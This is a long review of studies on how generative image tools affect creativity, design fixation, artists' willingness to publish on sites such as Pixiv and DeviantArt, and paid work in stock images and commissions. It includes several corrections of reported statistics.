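Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, asked 60 people, mostly students with some experience of visual design, to sketch as many ideas as they could for a chatbot's avatar. They had 20 minutes and drew by hand. Everyone saw the same example avatar, which had 14 distinctive features. A third of them worked without help, a third could look for inspiration with Google's image search, and a third could use an image generator, Midjourney V4. Two raters who did not know the purpose of the experiment counted the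 features that each sketch shared with the example:

$$\text{fixation score} = \frac{\text{features repeated from the example}}{14}$$

The published estimates imply that a typical sketch repeated about 24 per cent of the features when the participant had no help, 33 per cent with image search and 35 per cent with Midjourney. Both tools clearly increased copying, but the difference between them is well within the margin of error.

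The Midjourney and image search groups also tended to produce fewer sketches than the group without help, and the image search group produced the fewest. The Midjourney group's shortfall disappeared once the researchers accounted for the time each person spent sketching, since participants had spent the rest on prompts and looking at results. Some participants moved away from the example but became fixated on the generated pictures instead.

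The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about AI than its headline result suggests. Looking at finished pictures while trying to come up with ideas seems to narrow the ideas, whether the pictures come from a search engine or a generator. A generator may add another difficulty because the user has to write a prompt first, and someone who types in what is already on her mind gets back polished versions of it. The experiment took place in May 2023, and participants could steer the generator only with text. Newer tools might produce a different result, but better-looking pictures could just as easily be harder to ignore.

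### More creative, but no more useful

In *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied finished designs rather than idea sketches like those in the avatar experiment. They asked 36 people, mostly from a university community and all with some graphic design experience, to make social media advertisements for a research group's website. Each person worked for 25 minutes with an AI image tool, ChatGPT with DALL-E 3, and for 25 minutes without AI, using programs such as Photoshop or Canva. Half used AI first. Five members of the research group, acting as clients, and 155 online volunteers then rated the 105 eligible advertisements without knowing which ones involved AI.

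Clients rated the AI-assisted advertisements 0.8 points more creative on a seven-point scale, and volunteers rated them 0.9 points more creative. Both groups also found them weirder. But clients did not expect them to perform better, and volunteers were no more likely to say they would click on them. The estimated differences in usefulness were practically zero. Creativity combines novelty and value, and AI had raised only the novelty.

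The clients' comments help explain why. They liked the bright colours and striking compositions but complained that some designs were too busy and that the text was hard to read. Later generators render text much better, which may have solved part of the problem. The designers didn't clearly favour their AI work either. When asked to name their best advertisement, 17 chose one made with AI and 19 chose one made without it.

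The two teams measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the avatar experiment, in which people with Midjourney had slightly less original ideas. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues counted an idea as original if few other participants had it, while Fu and colleagues asked people how creative each advertisement looked. An elaborate, colourful picture can look creative on its own and still resemble what everybody else is making.

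Fu and colleagues also tested whether using AI changed how people thought afterwards. After each session, participants listed unusual uses for everyday objects, a common test of divergent thinking (the ability to come up with many varied ideas). On average, AI made no difference. However, the 12 people who had never used generative AI for design listed about 14 uses after the AI session, compared with 12.5 after the session without AI, and their uses fell into more categories. The 24 people with experience showed no such gain. A new tool may stimulate people until they get used to it, but with 12 people and several comparisons, the result may also be due to chance.

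### What people are rewarded for

The findings from YouTube and coding contests suggest that competition for an audience may protect variety. Jo and Raghavan (2026) tested a similar idea in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, but they studied people writing with GPT-5 mini rather than making pictures.

In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and in another, 400 people wrote sales pitches for a digital camera. Half of each group had access to the AI. Separately, half could earn a bonus for originality compared with other participants, and the other half could earn one for meeting a quality standard.

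The AI's first full drafts were strikingly alike, and many of the stories opened with someone waking up. After people revised them, the final versions were much more varied. Among people who used AI to write the sales pitches, the originality bonus increased variety on six of seven measures. The smaller story trial had results in the same direction, but they were too uncertain to be strong evidence. Even with the bonus, work written with AI was generally still more alike than work written without it.

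In the sales pitch trial, participants offered a bonus for originality still used the AI, but they kept less of its text than those offered a bonus for quality. The median share of text that came from the AI was 67 per cent with the originality bonus and 87 per cent with the quality bonus. Participants with more AI experience tended to keep more of its text, so practice alone does not seem to make people's writing more varied.

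The bonus may not explain the whole difference. In the story trial, Jo and Raghavan told one group to imagine a competition with thousands of entries and the other to imagine an introductory writing class, which could have changed how people wrote even without money. Still, the experiment shows that the degree of homogenisation depends on more than the tool. If the same holds for pictures, a client who wants something acceptable by the end of the day will get more uniform work than a gallery looking for originality, even when both hire people who use the same generator.

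### What artists want help with and what they keep

Beginners often want help making a picture rather than a finished one. Peng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation*, interviewed 13 artists about the early stages of their work and identified four needs: finding reference pictures faster, seeing how several references would look combined, getting feedback, and learning new techniques and styles. Because the interviews covered only the early stages, they do not show how many beginners would also like a program to finish the picture.

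Rajabli, Wiethoff and Zhang (2026), in *Artly*, built a feedback tool for artists. The artist uploads an unfinished illustration, and a language model comments on its anatomy, perspective, colour and so on. Thirty-eight digital artists, with an average age of 22, tried it on their own work. Twenty of them could also have an image generator make variations of their drawing as references, but only eight did. Those eight tended to feel more creative afterwards than the others but reported slightly fewer new ideas. These differences are too small to support a conclusion.

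Twenty-five participants said the written feedback was helpful, but the few professionals in the group were less impressed. One objected that there was no way to tell whether the AI understood what an artist was trying to do. The audience was also friendly, because Rajabli, a professional digital artist with a large online following, recruited participants through his own network and included his own tutorials in the tool. Even so, 11 participants said that tools like this did not address their main objections to AI, such as copyright infringement and the replacement of artists.

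Artists usually refuse to hand over the part of their work that they identify with. One painter in Meng and colleagues' study uses AI for some of a picture but always does certain parts herself, such as the character's face. Two others said they would use it only for early ideas or references. Of Jiang and colleagues' respondents, 85 per cent never use generative AI of any kind in their work, but some use text tools for related chores, such as transcribing meetings or finding keywords for an online shop.

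Some artists think a work belongs to whoever had the idea, and care less about who carries it out. Jovanovska, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Man, Machine, and Masterpiece*, interviewed two digital artists, each with 22 years of experience. Both held that whoever has the concept is the author. On this view, AI raises no new problem about authorship. One of the artists had invited visitors to destroy a violin as part of a work, and did not regard them as the work's owners. The other pointed out that Michelangelo had assistants in the Sistine Chapel.

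Jovanovska and colleagues then showed artists videos of an imaginary program that divides ownership by percentages. In one version, the artist gets 30 per cent for the prompt and 15 for refinements, and the AI gets the remaining 55. The researchers concluded from the artists' responses that such measurements do not fit how artists understand their own intentions.

Not everyone believes that only the concept matters. One illustrator in Jiang and colleagues' survey cared where the execution came from, and stopped experimenting with Midjourney after learning that its makers had used artists' work without permission.

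### The Ghibli-style pictures of March 2025

Most people who generate pictures are not artists and do not want to be. In late March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and within days people were filling social media with family photographs, pets and memes redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. Critics circulated a remark by its co-founder Hayao Miyazaki, who had called an AI animation "an insult to life itself". The remark predated these pictures, and Jovanovska and colleagues mention that people had already recalled it during earlier disputes over AI art.

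By the usual measures, these pictures contain hardly any creativity. The style belonged to the studio, the program did the drawing, and other users had the idea of combining the two. The two experienced artists would presumably agree, since most participants contributed no more to the concept than the visitors did to the violin piece.

The pictures could still express something. A man who turns a photograph of his late dog into a film still and sends it to his sister has chosen the photograph, the mood and the recipient. The picture means a lot to the two of them but not to anyone else. Choosing a greeting card or putting one's face through a painted board at the seaside is a similar kind of expression. It is personal and social, and does not have to be original.

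Such pictures appear on the same screens as everything else, so a style that delights someone who uses it once can tire people who scroll past it all day. Six of the painters in Meng and colleagues' 2025 study said they had grown weary of AI images, which seemed too perfect and too similar.

### Learning to draw and learning to see

The best argument for image generators is that they let people take part who could not before. Someone may have a picture in mind but lack the years of practice, the money for lessons or the steady hands to draw it. Peng and colleagues describe the hope that people with little training could develop skills, enjoy making art and come to appreciate it more.

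The argument against the tools is that drawing is also how people learn to see. Anyone who has tried to draw a hand knows how little they had noticed about hands. Amit Zoran, a professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, describes a "decoupling". According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study says AI is not killing art*, he means that people can now produce sophisticated work without the personal development it used to require.

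Some evidence suggests that artists see differently. Eisenmann and colleagues cite a 2001 study by the psychologist Kozbelt, in which art students did better than other students both at copying pictures by drawing and at visual tasks that involved no drawing. Practice may have improved their visual perception, but people with unusually good visual perception may also be more likely to study art. Comparing students cannot distinguish between these explanations.

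Both sides can cite the experiment with artists and laypeople. The artists wrote better prompts, so their training helped even when they weren't drawing. But their lead was so small that a beginner might reasonably ask whether 20 years of practice is worthwhile. If enough beginners decide it isn't, fewer people will be trained, even though training helps people get more out of the generator.

Zoran replies that creativity keeps its value but moves to other activities, such as experimenting, interpreting and working with the technology. That may be true of someone with a trained eye, but it is less reassuring for a beginner, who would have to learn to judge pictures without having struggled to make any. Fu and colleagues cite earlier research in which junior designers feared that their skills would decline and that they would get fewer chances to develop them. One of the painters in Meng and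 colleagues' study now generates rough client sketches, the sort of task on which a junior artist might have practised.

What people lose by using an image generator depends on what they would have done without it. A 50-year-old who was never going to take drawing lessons loses nothing by generating a picture, and may enjoy it. A 12-year-old girl who would have filled sketchbooks, but generates pictures instead, may lose a good deal. A tool that criticises her drawings could teach her things that a tool that replaces them could not. To measure this loss, researchers would have to follow beginners with and without generators for several years, then test how well both groups draw and see without the tools.

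## Do artists who avoid the tools publish less or make different things?

Artists who avoid image generators published fewer works on at least three large art sites in 2022 and 2023, after AI pictures or an AI tool arrived there. Most estimates of the decline are between 10 and 21 per cent. Some of these artists also seem to have changed their subjects, although the evidence for that is weaker. Economists call it crowding out when competition from AI-made work reduces human-made work. But an artist may also stop posting because she doesn't want a company to train on her pictures, and she may still draw as much as before.

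### Illustrators on Pixiv

Pixiv is the world's largest site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, analysed nearly 10.5 million works posted there between April 2021 and March 2023 to see what changed after the American company Anlatan launched the NovelAI image generator on 3 October 2022. NovelAI specialised in this style and cost as little as 10 dollars a month. DALL-E and Midjourney were already available, but few people on Pixiv used them. By July 2025 the site had about 360,000 posts tagged NovelAI and fewer than 12,000 for each of the other two.

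In November 2022, AI pictures made up about 22 per cent of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4 per cent of new comics. A comic needs the same character, with the same hair and clothes, in panel after panel, and the generators of 2022 changed these details each time. Kim and colleagues therefore used comic artists as the comparison group for illustrators in a difference-in-differences analysis, since a holiday or a change in the site's popularity should affect both groups. They also compared artists who drew the same franchise in the same month, so that a new Pokémon game, for example, would not distort the result. Before the launch, the two groups' output had followed similar trends.

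Hardly any established artists switched to AI. Of the 674,668 illustrators who had posted before the launch, fewer than 0.5 per cent went on to make more than half of their later posts with it. Illustrators who joined after the launch posted almost 90 per cent of the AI work. Newcomers who mainly used AI averaged 15 posts a month, compared with 3 for other newcomers and 1.6 for established illustrators. Like the Boston University studies, these figures rely mainly on artists' own labels, though Pixiv also runs detection software.

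Relative to comic artists, established illustrators uploaded 10.1 per cent fewer works after the launch, or about one picture fewer every six months for the average illustrator. The most productive 1 per cent, who had posted about 12 or more works a month, cut back by around 15 per cent, while the less productive half posted 7 per cent more. Kim and colleagues speculate that some in this less productive half were using AI for sketches or details. They point out that studies of prominent artists will tend to find larger falls than studies of all artists.

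Commercial illustrators, who regularly linked to sites where they sold subscriptions or books, uploaded 14.3 per cent fewer works relative to commercial comic artists, while other illustrators uploaded 9.4 per cent fewer relative to other comic artists. The two figures have different baselines, because commercial comic artists had raised their output by about 12 per cent relative to other comic artists. Combining the published estimates shows that commercial illustrators did not withdraw more than illustrators with no money at stake, and that their output held up about 6 per cent better. They may still have missed out on a rise that they would otherwise have shared with commercial comic artists.

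The overall estimate is also relative, which may explain why simpler counts suggest less harm. Wei and Tyson (2023), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media*, tracked activity on Pixiv from January 2022 to January 2024 without a comparison group. Artists with old accounts seemed to stay as active as before. Both results can be right if comic artists increased their output while illustrators' output stayed the same. Viewers tired of AI illustrations may also have turned to comics and encouraged comic artists to post more, in which case the 10.1 per cent estimate overstates the harm to illustrators. If AI discouraged comic artists as well, the estimate understates that harm.

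The same comparison would not work today. Google's 2026 models can keep several characters recognisable across a series of pictures, so comic artists have lost much of the protection they had in 2022.

### New subjects or new tags?

Artists on Pixiv label their work with tags such as "black hair" or "school uniform", which viewers use to search. Kim and colleagues identified the 10 per cent of tags with the most AI pictures relative to how often artists had used them before. They looked at the 15 per cent of illustrators whose usual tags were the most exposed to AI pictures. Before the launch, about 20 per cent of the tags these illustrators used were in that top tenth. Afterwards the share fell by about 2 percentage points, while other illustrators used those tags slightly more.

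Some of this apparent avoidance would probably have happened anyway. Suppose an illustrator went through a phase of drawing characters with cat ears in the summer of 2022. If AI users later flooded that tag, she would count as highly exposed, but she would probably draw fewer cat ears once the phase ended, whatever AI users did. This effect, called regression to the mean, would also explain why the less exposed illustrators moved in the opposite direction.

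A change in tags doesn't prove that the pictures changed, because Pixiv restricts the collection of images and Kim and colleagues had only the accompanying text. An artist who saw AI pictures filling the search results for "black hair" could drop the tag and keep drawing the same characters.

The evidence on franchises is closer to a measure of what artists drew. The 15 per cent of illustrators whose franchises were most exposed began to draw a wider range of them. Relative to other illustrators, the increase was 0.06 franchises a month, or one extra franchise a month for every 17 illustrators. Kim and colleagues interpret this as hedging, since someone who draws both Pokémon and Naruto is less vulnerable if AI pictures flood one of them. But illustrators who had concentrated on a single popular franchise were especially likely to count as highly exposed, and they had more room to add franchises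 than to drop them, so AI may not have caused all of the increase.

Artists who wanted to avoid AI users still had plenty of subjects to choose from. According to Wei and Tyson, nearly half of the works tagged with female characters in April 2023 were AI-generated, but only a small fraction of those tagged with male characters were. AI also raised the share of sexual content from about 20 per cent of new works to more than 30 per cent. Themes across the site became less varied, but this narrowing disappeared when Wei and Tyson left out works with female characters. AI users' preferences therefore explain the narrowing better than any change in what established artists drew.

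### When the site takes a side

Pixiv, which did not make NovelAI, required users to label AI-generated work, let viewers filter it out and ranked it separately. DeviantArt launched its own generator, DreamUp, on 11 November 2022 and made every work on the site available as training data by default. Artists protested, and two days later DeviantArt reversed the default, but many had already closed their accounts or stopped posting.

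Lin estimates that digital artists who avoided AI posted 21 per cent fewer works, based on a comparison of 4,388 of them with 559 makers of jewellery, dolls, woodwork and other crafts. With a different statistical model the fall is 12 per cent and no longer statistically significant, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It may be larger than either figure, because the sample excludes artists who deleted their accounts before Lin collected the data.

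Artists showed no sign of holding back their best work. Lin matched pictures on DeviantArt with the same artists' posts on Instagram. Works posted on both sites had always received more Instagram likes than works posted only on Instagram, which suggests that artists chose their better pictures for DeviantArt. That gap did not change after DreamUp's launch. Artists whose earlier work had attracted more downloads or favourites also did not withdraw more than others.

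*Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, by Huang, Fu and Ghose, compares two Chinese sites that took opposite positions on AI-generated art. Lofter introduced an image generator in March 2023, and artists became less active there. Graffiti Kingdom banned AI-generated art, and artists became more active, even though the site had lost its AI uploads. Activity moved in opposite directions on the two sites within weeks, so a general change of mood about AI is unlikely to explain it.

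The Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026), a summary of a talk by Fu, puts the fall in artists' output on Lofter at more than 15 per cent. Lin reports that an earlier version of the study put it at 40 to 50 per cent. Again, the direction of the change is much more certain than its size. The most popular artists cut back the most, as did those who also posted on other sites.

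Lofter withdrew the tool within a month, but activity stayed lower for at least six months. If artists had objected only to the tool, they should have come back. Huang and colleagues argue that artists were reacting to what the launch implied about Lofter's commitment to human artists and the competition they would face there. In NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting*, Fu and Ghose argue more broadly that any company's decisions about how AI and people will work together show its staff and contributors how much it values their skills.

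Artists' own complaints support this reading. Only 7 per cent were about how the tool worked, according to the Marketing Science Institute. The rest were broader, mainly that AI would replace artists, that its pictures were poor and that it infringed copyright. However, people who write angry posts may have different reasons from people who quietly stop uploading.

### Attention, competition or training data

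These studies suggest that artists may publish less because they lose viewers' attention, face direct competition from AI pictures, or refuse to supply training data.

The evidence for lost attention is strongest on Pixiv, where viewers can bookmark a picture to save it and the site records the date. Kim and colleagues found that bookmarks per illustration fell by 28 to 32 per cent relative to comics after NovelAI's launch. The drop matters to artists who hope to turn admirers into paying subscribers.

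Wei and Tyson's counts fit that estimate. By spring 2023, people were posting over 50 per cent more new works a week than before AI pictures arrived, but the number of comments had not grown. In April, AI works received about 32 per cent of the bookmarks on new work. If total bookmarks had stayed the same, human artists would have lost about a third of theirs.

To test for direct competition, Kim and colleagues calculated how heavily AI users had moved into each franchise:

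$$\text{AI invasion} = \frac{\text{AI illustrations per month after the launch}}{\text{all illustrations per month before the launch}}$$

A score of 0.5 means that AI users now post half as many pictures of a franchise each month as all users combined did before. The video game Genshin Impact had the highest score, while Detective Conan's was close to zero. Human illustrators lost more bookmarks in franchises with higher scores, and this pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance. They also reduced their uploads more in those franchises, but the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.075).

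An increase in score from 0 to 0.5 is associated with about 45 per cent fewer bookmarks per picture but only 7 per cent fewer uploads. If lost attention were the main reason people stopped posting, uploads should have fallen much more in the worst-hit franchises. Perhaps many illustrators draw Genshin Impact characters because they love the game, and keep posting even when fewer people notice. Six months may also have been too short a time for them to give up.

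Lost attention and direct competition are hard to separate on Pixiv because the pictures compete for attention. DeviantArt offers a better test because artists there posted less without clearly losing viewers. Lin found no significant change in views or downloads per work and concluded that copyright concerns were the more likely reason artists posted less. But the estimate for views is consistent with anything from a loss of about a quarter to a gain of more than a third. One of Lin's two methods also shows 22 per cent fewer favourites per work, which Lin attributes to a few extremely popular pictures. Lost attention may therefore be part of the reason artists posted less on DeviantArt too.

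The best evidence that artists respond to AI training itself, apart from competition with generated images, comes from photography before image generators reached the public. In 2020 Unsplash, a site where photographers give away pictures, released 25,000 of them for training commercial AI. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* describes a study by Christian Peukert and colleagues of how photographers responded. Lin reports that those whose pictures were in the collection cut their uploads by 40 per cent compared with other contributors and were more likely to leave. They had not yet lost viewers or work to generated pictures, although some may have seen the competition coming. They had also already agreed to let strangers use their photographs for free, so their objection seems to have been to AI training in particular.

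The photographers who kept uploading also shifted toward pictures more like those already on the site, judging by keywords. The most exposed illustrators on Pixiv seem to have done the opposite. The difference makes sense if the photographers were holding back their more distinctive work from the training data, while the illustrators were trying to stand out from AI pictures.

The choice of comparison group also helps to separate the explanations. Kim and colleagues compared illustrators on Pixiv with comic artists, who had much the same reason to withhold their work because a company can train on comics as easily as on illustrations. Any withdrawal the two groups shared cancels out, so the 10.1 per cent mostly reflects attention and competition, and the total withdrawal from Pixiv may have been larger. Lin compared artists on DeviantArt with makers of dolls and jewellery, who had less to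 fear from either imitation or competition, so the 21 per cent can include both effects.

The increase in artists' posting after Graffiti Kingdom banned AI pictures is harder to explain by concern about training data alone. The ban could not stop outside companies from copying work posted on the site to train their models, so artists who cared only about training would have had little reason to post more. They probably also welcomed less competition, or a site that supported them.

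The best explanation varies by site. Competition for attention best explains what happened on Pixiv, where AI pictures arrived in huge numbers. On DeviantArt and Lofter, the site owners' decisions seem to have mattered more. Many artists also object morally to AI training on their work, whether or not they lose viewers to it.

### Publishing less or making less?

An artist who posts fewer pictures may be drawing less, posting elsewhere or keeping more work to herself. Lin checked this for 1,467 artists who had professional or business accounts on Instagram. Relative to craft makers, the digital artists among them posted 24 per cent fewer works on DeviantArt after DreamUp's launch, but their posting on Instagram did not clearly change. Lin concludes that they were making as much as before but showing less of it on DeviantArt.

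That is the most natural reading, but the Instagram estimate is also imprecise. It shows a fall of 6 per cent, with a margin of error from a fall of 18 per cent to a rise of 8, which does not rule out a modest decline in production. People with professional accounts also have an audience to maintain, so they may be more likely to keep working than hobbyists who posted only on DeviantArt.

Nobody has tracked whether the Pixiv illustrators post their work on other sites. Many artists on Pixiv use free pictures to advertise paid subscriptions to more of their work, on Patreon for example, so someone who posts less on Pixiv could be drawing just as much for her subscribers. On Lofter, artists with accounts elsewhere cut back more than those without, which also suggests that some of the missing work went to other sites.

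Some professionals are removing work from public view. In a January 2026 survey by the Association of Photographers, a British professional body, members reported fewer publicly visible pictures on their own websites than members had a year earlier. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) puts the fall at 46 per cent and reports that the association thinks the most likely reason is fear of illegal scraping, the automated copying of pictures from websites. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026) gives averages of 14,000 pictures per person in the earlier survey and 9,000 in the later one, a fall of 36 per cent. About 600 of the association's 3,000 members replied, and a few people with very large archives could shift these averages considerably. Commissioned work also declined over the same period, so some photographers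 may have had less to show.

Wei and Tyson counted 69,326 people who began posting human-made work on Pixiv in the first four months of 2022 and 66,463 in the same months of 2023, a fall of about 4 per cent. The number recovered after Pixiv introduced stricter rules on AI in May 2023, including a ban on using it to imitate a particular artist's style. A small difference between two years could have many causes. But a lasting fall among newcomers would be more worrying than an established artist's move to Instagram, because some of the people who didn't start posting might never take up drawing seriously.

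Even if artists make as much as before, withdrawing their work from public view leaves other artists with less to learn from. Lin points out that artists learn from seeing one another's work. If a painter keeps her pictures in a folder or shows them only to subscribers, a teenager looking for something to study won't find them.

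## What has happened to paid work for illustrators, photographers and designers?

Sales of human-made pictures fell by roughly 30 per cent on one large stock-image marketplace after it began accepting AI images. Many freelance illustrators and photographers also report losing commissions. Official statistics on American artists show no general fall in earnings, but they end in 2024 and include many occupations that image generators barely affect. Total spending on one kind of illustration rose on a Chinese commissioning site.

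### A marketplace that let AI images in

Stock images are ready-made pictures that businesses, bloggers and journalists license instead of commissioning their own. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies one of the largest sites that sell them. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. The site barred AI images that featured real brands because of copyright concerns, so a search for "tennis ball" could return AI images but a search for "Starbucks" could not.

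Goldberg and Lam treated each search keyword as a small market and used difference-in-differences to compare 1,445 ordinary markets with 395 branded ones. The two groups had followed similar trends before the announcement. The site charges the same price for every image and pays sellers a third of it, so sellers cannot compete on price and their income depends on how many images they sell. Sellers who hide their use of AI risk losing their accounts, which makes its AI labels more reliable than those on hobby sites.

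The study's best-known figures are a 78 per cent rise in new images and a 39 per cent rise in sales, which Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, also reports. Both are too low. Goldberg and Lam estimated changes in the logarithm of each quantity, and a large change in a logarithm is not the same as a percentage change. Their estimate for new images was 0.786, which converts to a rise of 119 per cent:

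$$e^{0.786} - 1 \approx 1.19$$

With the same conversion, the 39 per cent increase in sales becomes 48 per cent. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives revised estimates from a later version of the study.

| Change relative to branded markets | Goldberg and Lam, converted | Goldberg, revised |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
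| Active sellers | +88% | +47% |
| Active sellers of images made without AI | −22% | −29% |
| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

The fall in sales of human-made images is the firmest result. The growth in total sales is much less certain. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold but not when, so they assumed that any image that sold did so in its first month. When they allowed for the usual delay between publication and sale, the rise in total sales shrank from 48 to 13 per cent, while the fall for human-made images stayed at about a third.

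Before AI images arrived, buyers in the ordinary markets chose about 24 of every 100 new pictures. The estimates imply that they would now choose about 18 of every 100 made without AI. Because the price is fixed, a photographer's income per picture would fall by about a quarter, and she would have to make more pictures or better ones to make up the loss.

In the six months between the announcement and the change in policy, before sellers faced any AI competition on the site, the number of people selling human-made images fell by about 16 per cent. Those who left may have expected to lose sales, or may have objected to the policy, as artists on DeviantArt and Lofter did. Others may have stayed but switched entirely to AI images, which would also remove them from the count.

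Goldberg told Waikar that the sellers who left were probably the weaker ones. The evidence is that the remaining human-made images scored slightly higher for quality. But the score comes from a program trained to predict which pictures sell, so it shows that the pictures that disappeared were less saleable, which may have little to do with how good they were. Sales of human-made images also became concentrated among fewer sellers, which Goldberg and Lam take as a sign that some fairly successful sellers left too.

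The comparison would overstate the losses if photographers responded to AI by photographing more branded products, because the comparison markets would then have grown. Goldberg and Lam repeated the analysis with comparison markets whose pictures were as different as possible from those in the affected markets, and the estimated fall in new human-made images shrank from 20 to 13 per cent. Another way of matching the markets raised it to 30 per cent. The fall is clear, but its size depends a good deal on the method.

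Chakrabarty and colleagues found similar harm in the book market, where the arrival of many AI-generated books reduced sales of books written by people. They attribute this to the number of AI-generated books, so a large volume of mediocre work could hurt authors even if no single AI-generated book could replace theirs.

### Are niches more exposed?

Goldberg and Lam's estimates don't support the claim in their introduction that production in niche markets tipped almost completely to AI. The number of new human-made images fell by 13 per cent in the smaller half of the markets, compared with 25 per cent in the larger half. Total output grew by about 160 per cent in the smaller markets and 85 per cent in the larger ones, so AI sellers added proportionally more in the smaller markets, but they mostly added to what people were already making. According to Goldberg's revised results, human-made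 production has been moving into niches, the opposite of what one would expect if AI had taken them over.

The fall in new human-made images also varied with subject, from 17 per cent in markets that mainly showed people to 23 per cent in the others. The site requires a signed release from anyone recognisable in a picture. Goldberg and Lam suggest that this rule helps photographers who work with real models, since a generated face may resemble someone who has not signed one.

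### How variety can rise while novelty falls

Goldberg and Lam also report that AI increased variety, which seems to contradict Zhou and Lee's finding that adopters' pictures became less novel on average. The increase was small. In the paper's detailed estimates, new images became about 3 per cent less similar to the market's earlier average, and their spread grew by about 6 per cent, although the introduction gives the increase as 28 to 35 per cent.

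Both findings can be true, because variety describes a whole collection and average novelty describes a typical work. Suppose the market for tennis ball images contains 1,000 photographs of balls on courts, and sellers add 500 AI images of tennis balls as planets. The market is now more varied because buyers can get a new kind of picture. But only the earliest planet images differed from what was already for sale. The rest resemble them, so the typical new picture may be less original than a photograph of an unusual court.

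The two studies also compared new images with different baselines. Goldberg and Lam used the market's average before AI arrived, so the five-hundredth picture of a planet counted as just as unusual as the first. Zhou and Lee updated their collection every month, so each picture of a planet made the next month's planets less novel. A researcher could apply both methods to the same pictures and find rising variety with one and falling novelty with the other.

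Goldberg and Lam saw a pattern like this when they mapped eight randomly chosen markets. AI images mostly clustered densely in areas away from the older pictures, while human-made images tended to fill gaps among existing ones. In Goldberg's revised results, AI production is also heavily concentrated, which could limit its value to buyers, since someone who wants a picture of a tennis ball planet gains little from the four-hundredth version.

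### Commissions after the NovelAI leak

Unlike stock images, which are finished before anyone buys them, commissions start with a customer's request. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) studies commissions on Mihuashi, a leading Chinese site where customers post a description and a budget, then choose among interested artists.

On 6 October 2022, hackers leaked the NovelAI model, the anime generator that brought a wave of AI pictures to Pixiv. Few people in China had been able to use foreign image generators, but the leak let anyone with a suitable computer run one for free. Zhang and colleagues compared orders for tachie (full-body drawings of standing anime characters) with orders for wallpapers, which they thought NovelAI was unlikely to make well. Their data run from January 2022 to February 2023.

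They report that the average price fell by 64 per cent and the number of orders rose by 121 per cent. Taken literally, these figures mean that revenue fell by a fifth, since 36 per cent of the old price times 221 per cent of the old orders is about 80 per cent of the old revenue. Yet Zhang and colleagues report a 56 per cent rise. The explanation is again that all three figures are changes in logarithms. Converted properly, the price fell by 47 per cent and orders rose by 235 per cent, so revenue rose by 76 per cent:

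$$e^{-0.643} \times e^{1.21} \approx 0.526 \times 3.35 \approx 1.76$$

Most of the extra orders came from people who wanted a picture for personal use, and prices for commercial orders fell much less. The average price can drop when more low-priced orders come in, even if nobody's fee is cut. If ten clients pay 1,000 yuan each and twenty new ones pay 200 yuan each, the average drops from 1,000 to 467 yuan. Some fees probably did fall, but the study can't distinguish lower pay for the same work from payment for smaller jobs.

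The study also calculates revenue from the lower end of customers' posted budgets, and only about a third of the orders in its data were completed. Revenue from completed orders nearly doubled, so unfinished orders do not explain the increase. A bigger problem is that the study compares only two categories. Anything else that made anime characters more popular than wallpapers that winter would look like an effect of AI, and with so few categories, the reported statistical significance means little.

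Artists who had joined before the leak completed 97 per cent of later orders. Zhang and colleagues conclude that newcomers using AI did not displace human artists, and advise artists to embrace the technology. But an artist who joined in 2021 could have started generating pictures with AI in 2022, and the study doesn't record who did.

That gap explains much of the apparent conflict with the stock-image study. Total sales rose in both markets, but Goldberg and Lam could separate human-made images from AI ones, and found that the human-made part shrank. Nobody knows whether the same happened on Mihuashi, where artists who drew everything by hand may have lost orders to established colleagues who used AI.

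The way the sites work probably explains the rest. On the stock site, a new seller can upload hundreds of pictures and compete with everyone else, while the fixed price keeps images too expensive for customers with very small budgets. On Mihuashi, budgets could fall, so people who had never been able to afford a character drawing could order one. They still needed an artist because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the generators of the time could not make small corrections on request. Today's generators can change a character's hairstyle when asked, so the boom of 2022 is a poor guide to commissions in late 2026.

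Evidence from general freelance sites is less favourable to artists. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, found that freelancers in the most affected occupations on a large online labour market got less work and earned less after the release of ChatGPT, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. According to the research summary in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), highly rated freelancers were not protected, and job postings for image creation fell by 17 per cent. These studies measure jobs and payments on a site, so they don't depend on what freelancers believe about AI, but they miss any work that freelancers find elsewhere.

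### Wages and jobs in national statistics

Official data cover a much wider group. In *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, Makridis (2025) used American employer and household surveys from 2017 to 2024 to compare artistic occupations by how many of their tasks language models could help with. The more exposed occupations showed little sign of falling earnings through 2023. Their employment grew more slowly in 2023 in some versions of the analysis but not in others. A version of the paper appeared in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026.

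In an article for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis explains that working hours changed more clearly than earnings. One possible reason is that AI leads to more drafts and coordination without higher pay. If so, stable annual earnings could hide a fall in hourly pay. Makridis also expects hiring and contracts to change before wages do, so the uncertain employment result is worth watching.

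For illustrators and photographers, however, these findings are weak evidence in either direction. The study measures exposure to language models, which write text, and "artists" includes musicians, dancers and writers. An illustrator may have fewer tasks that ChatGPT can do than a writer has, but still be highly exposed to Midjourney. If image generators cut illustrators' pay, this method could even count the loss among the less exposed occupations, which would make the more exposed ones look better by comparison.

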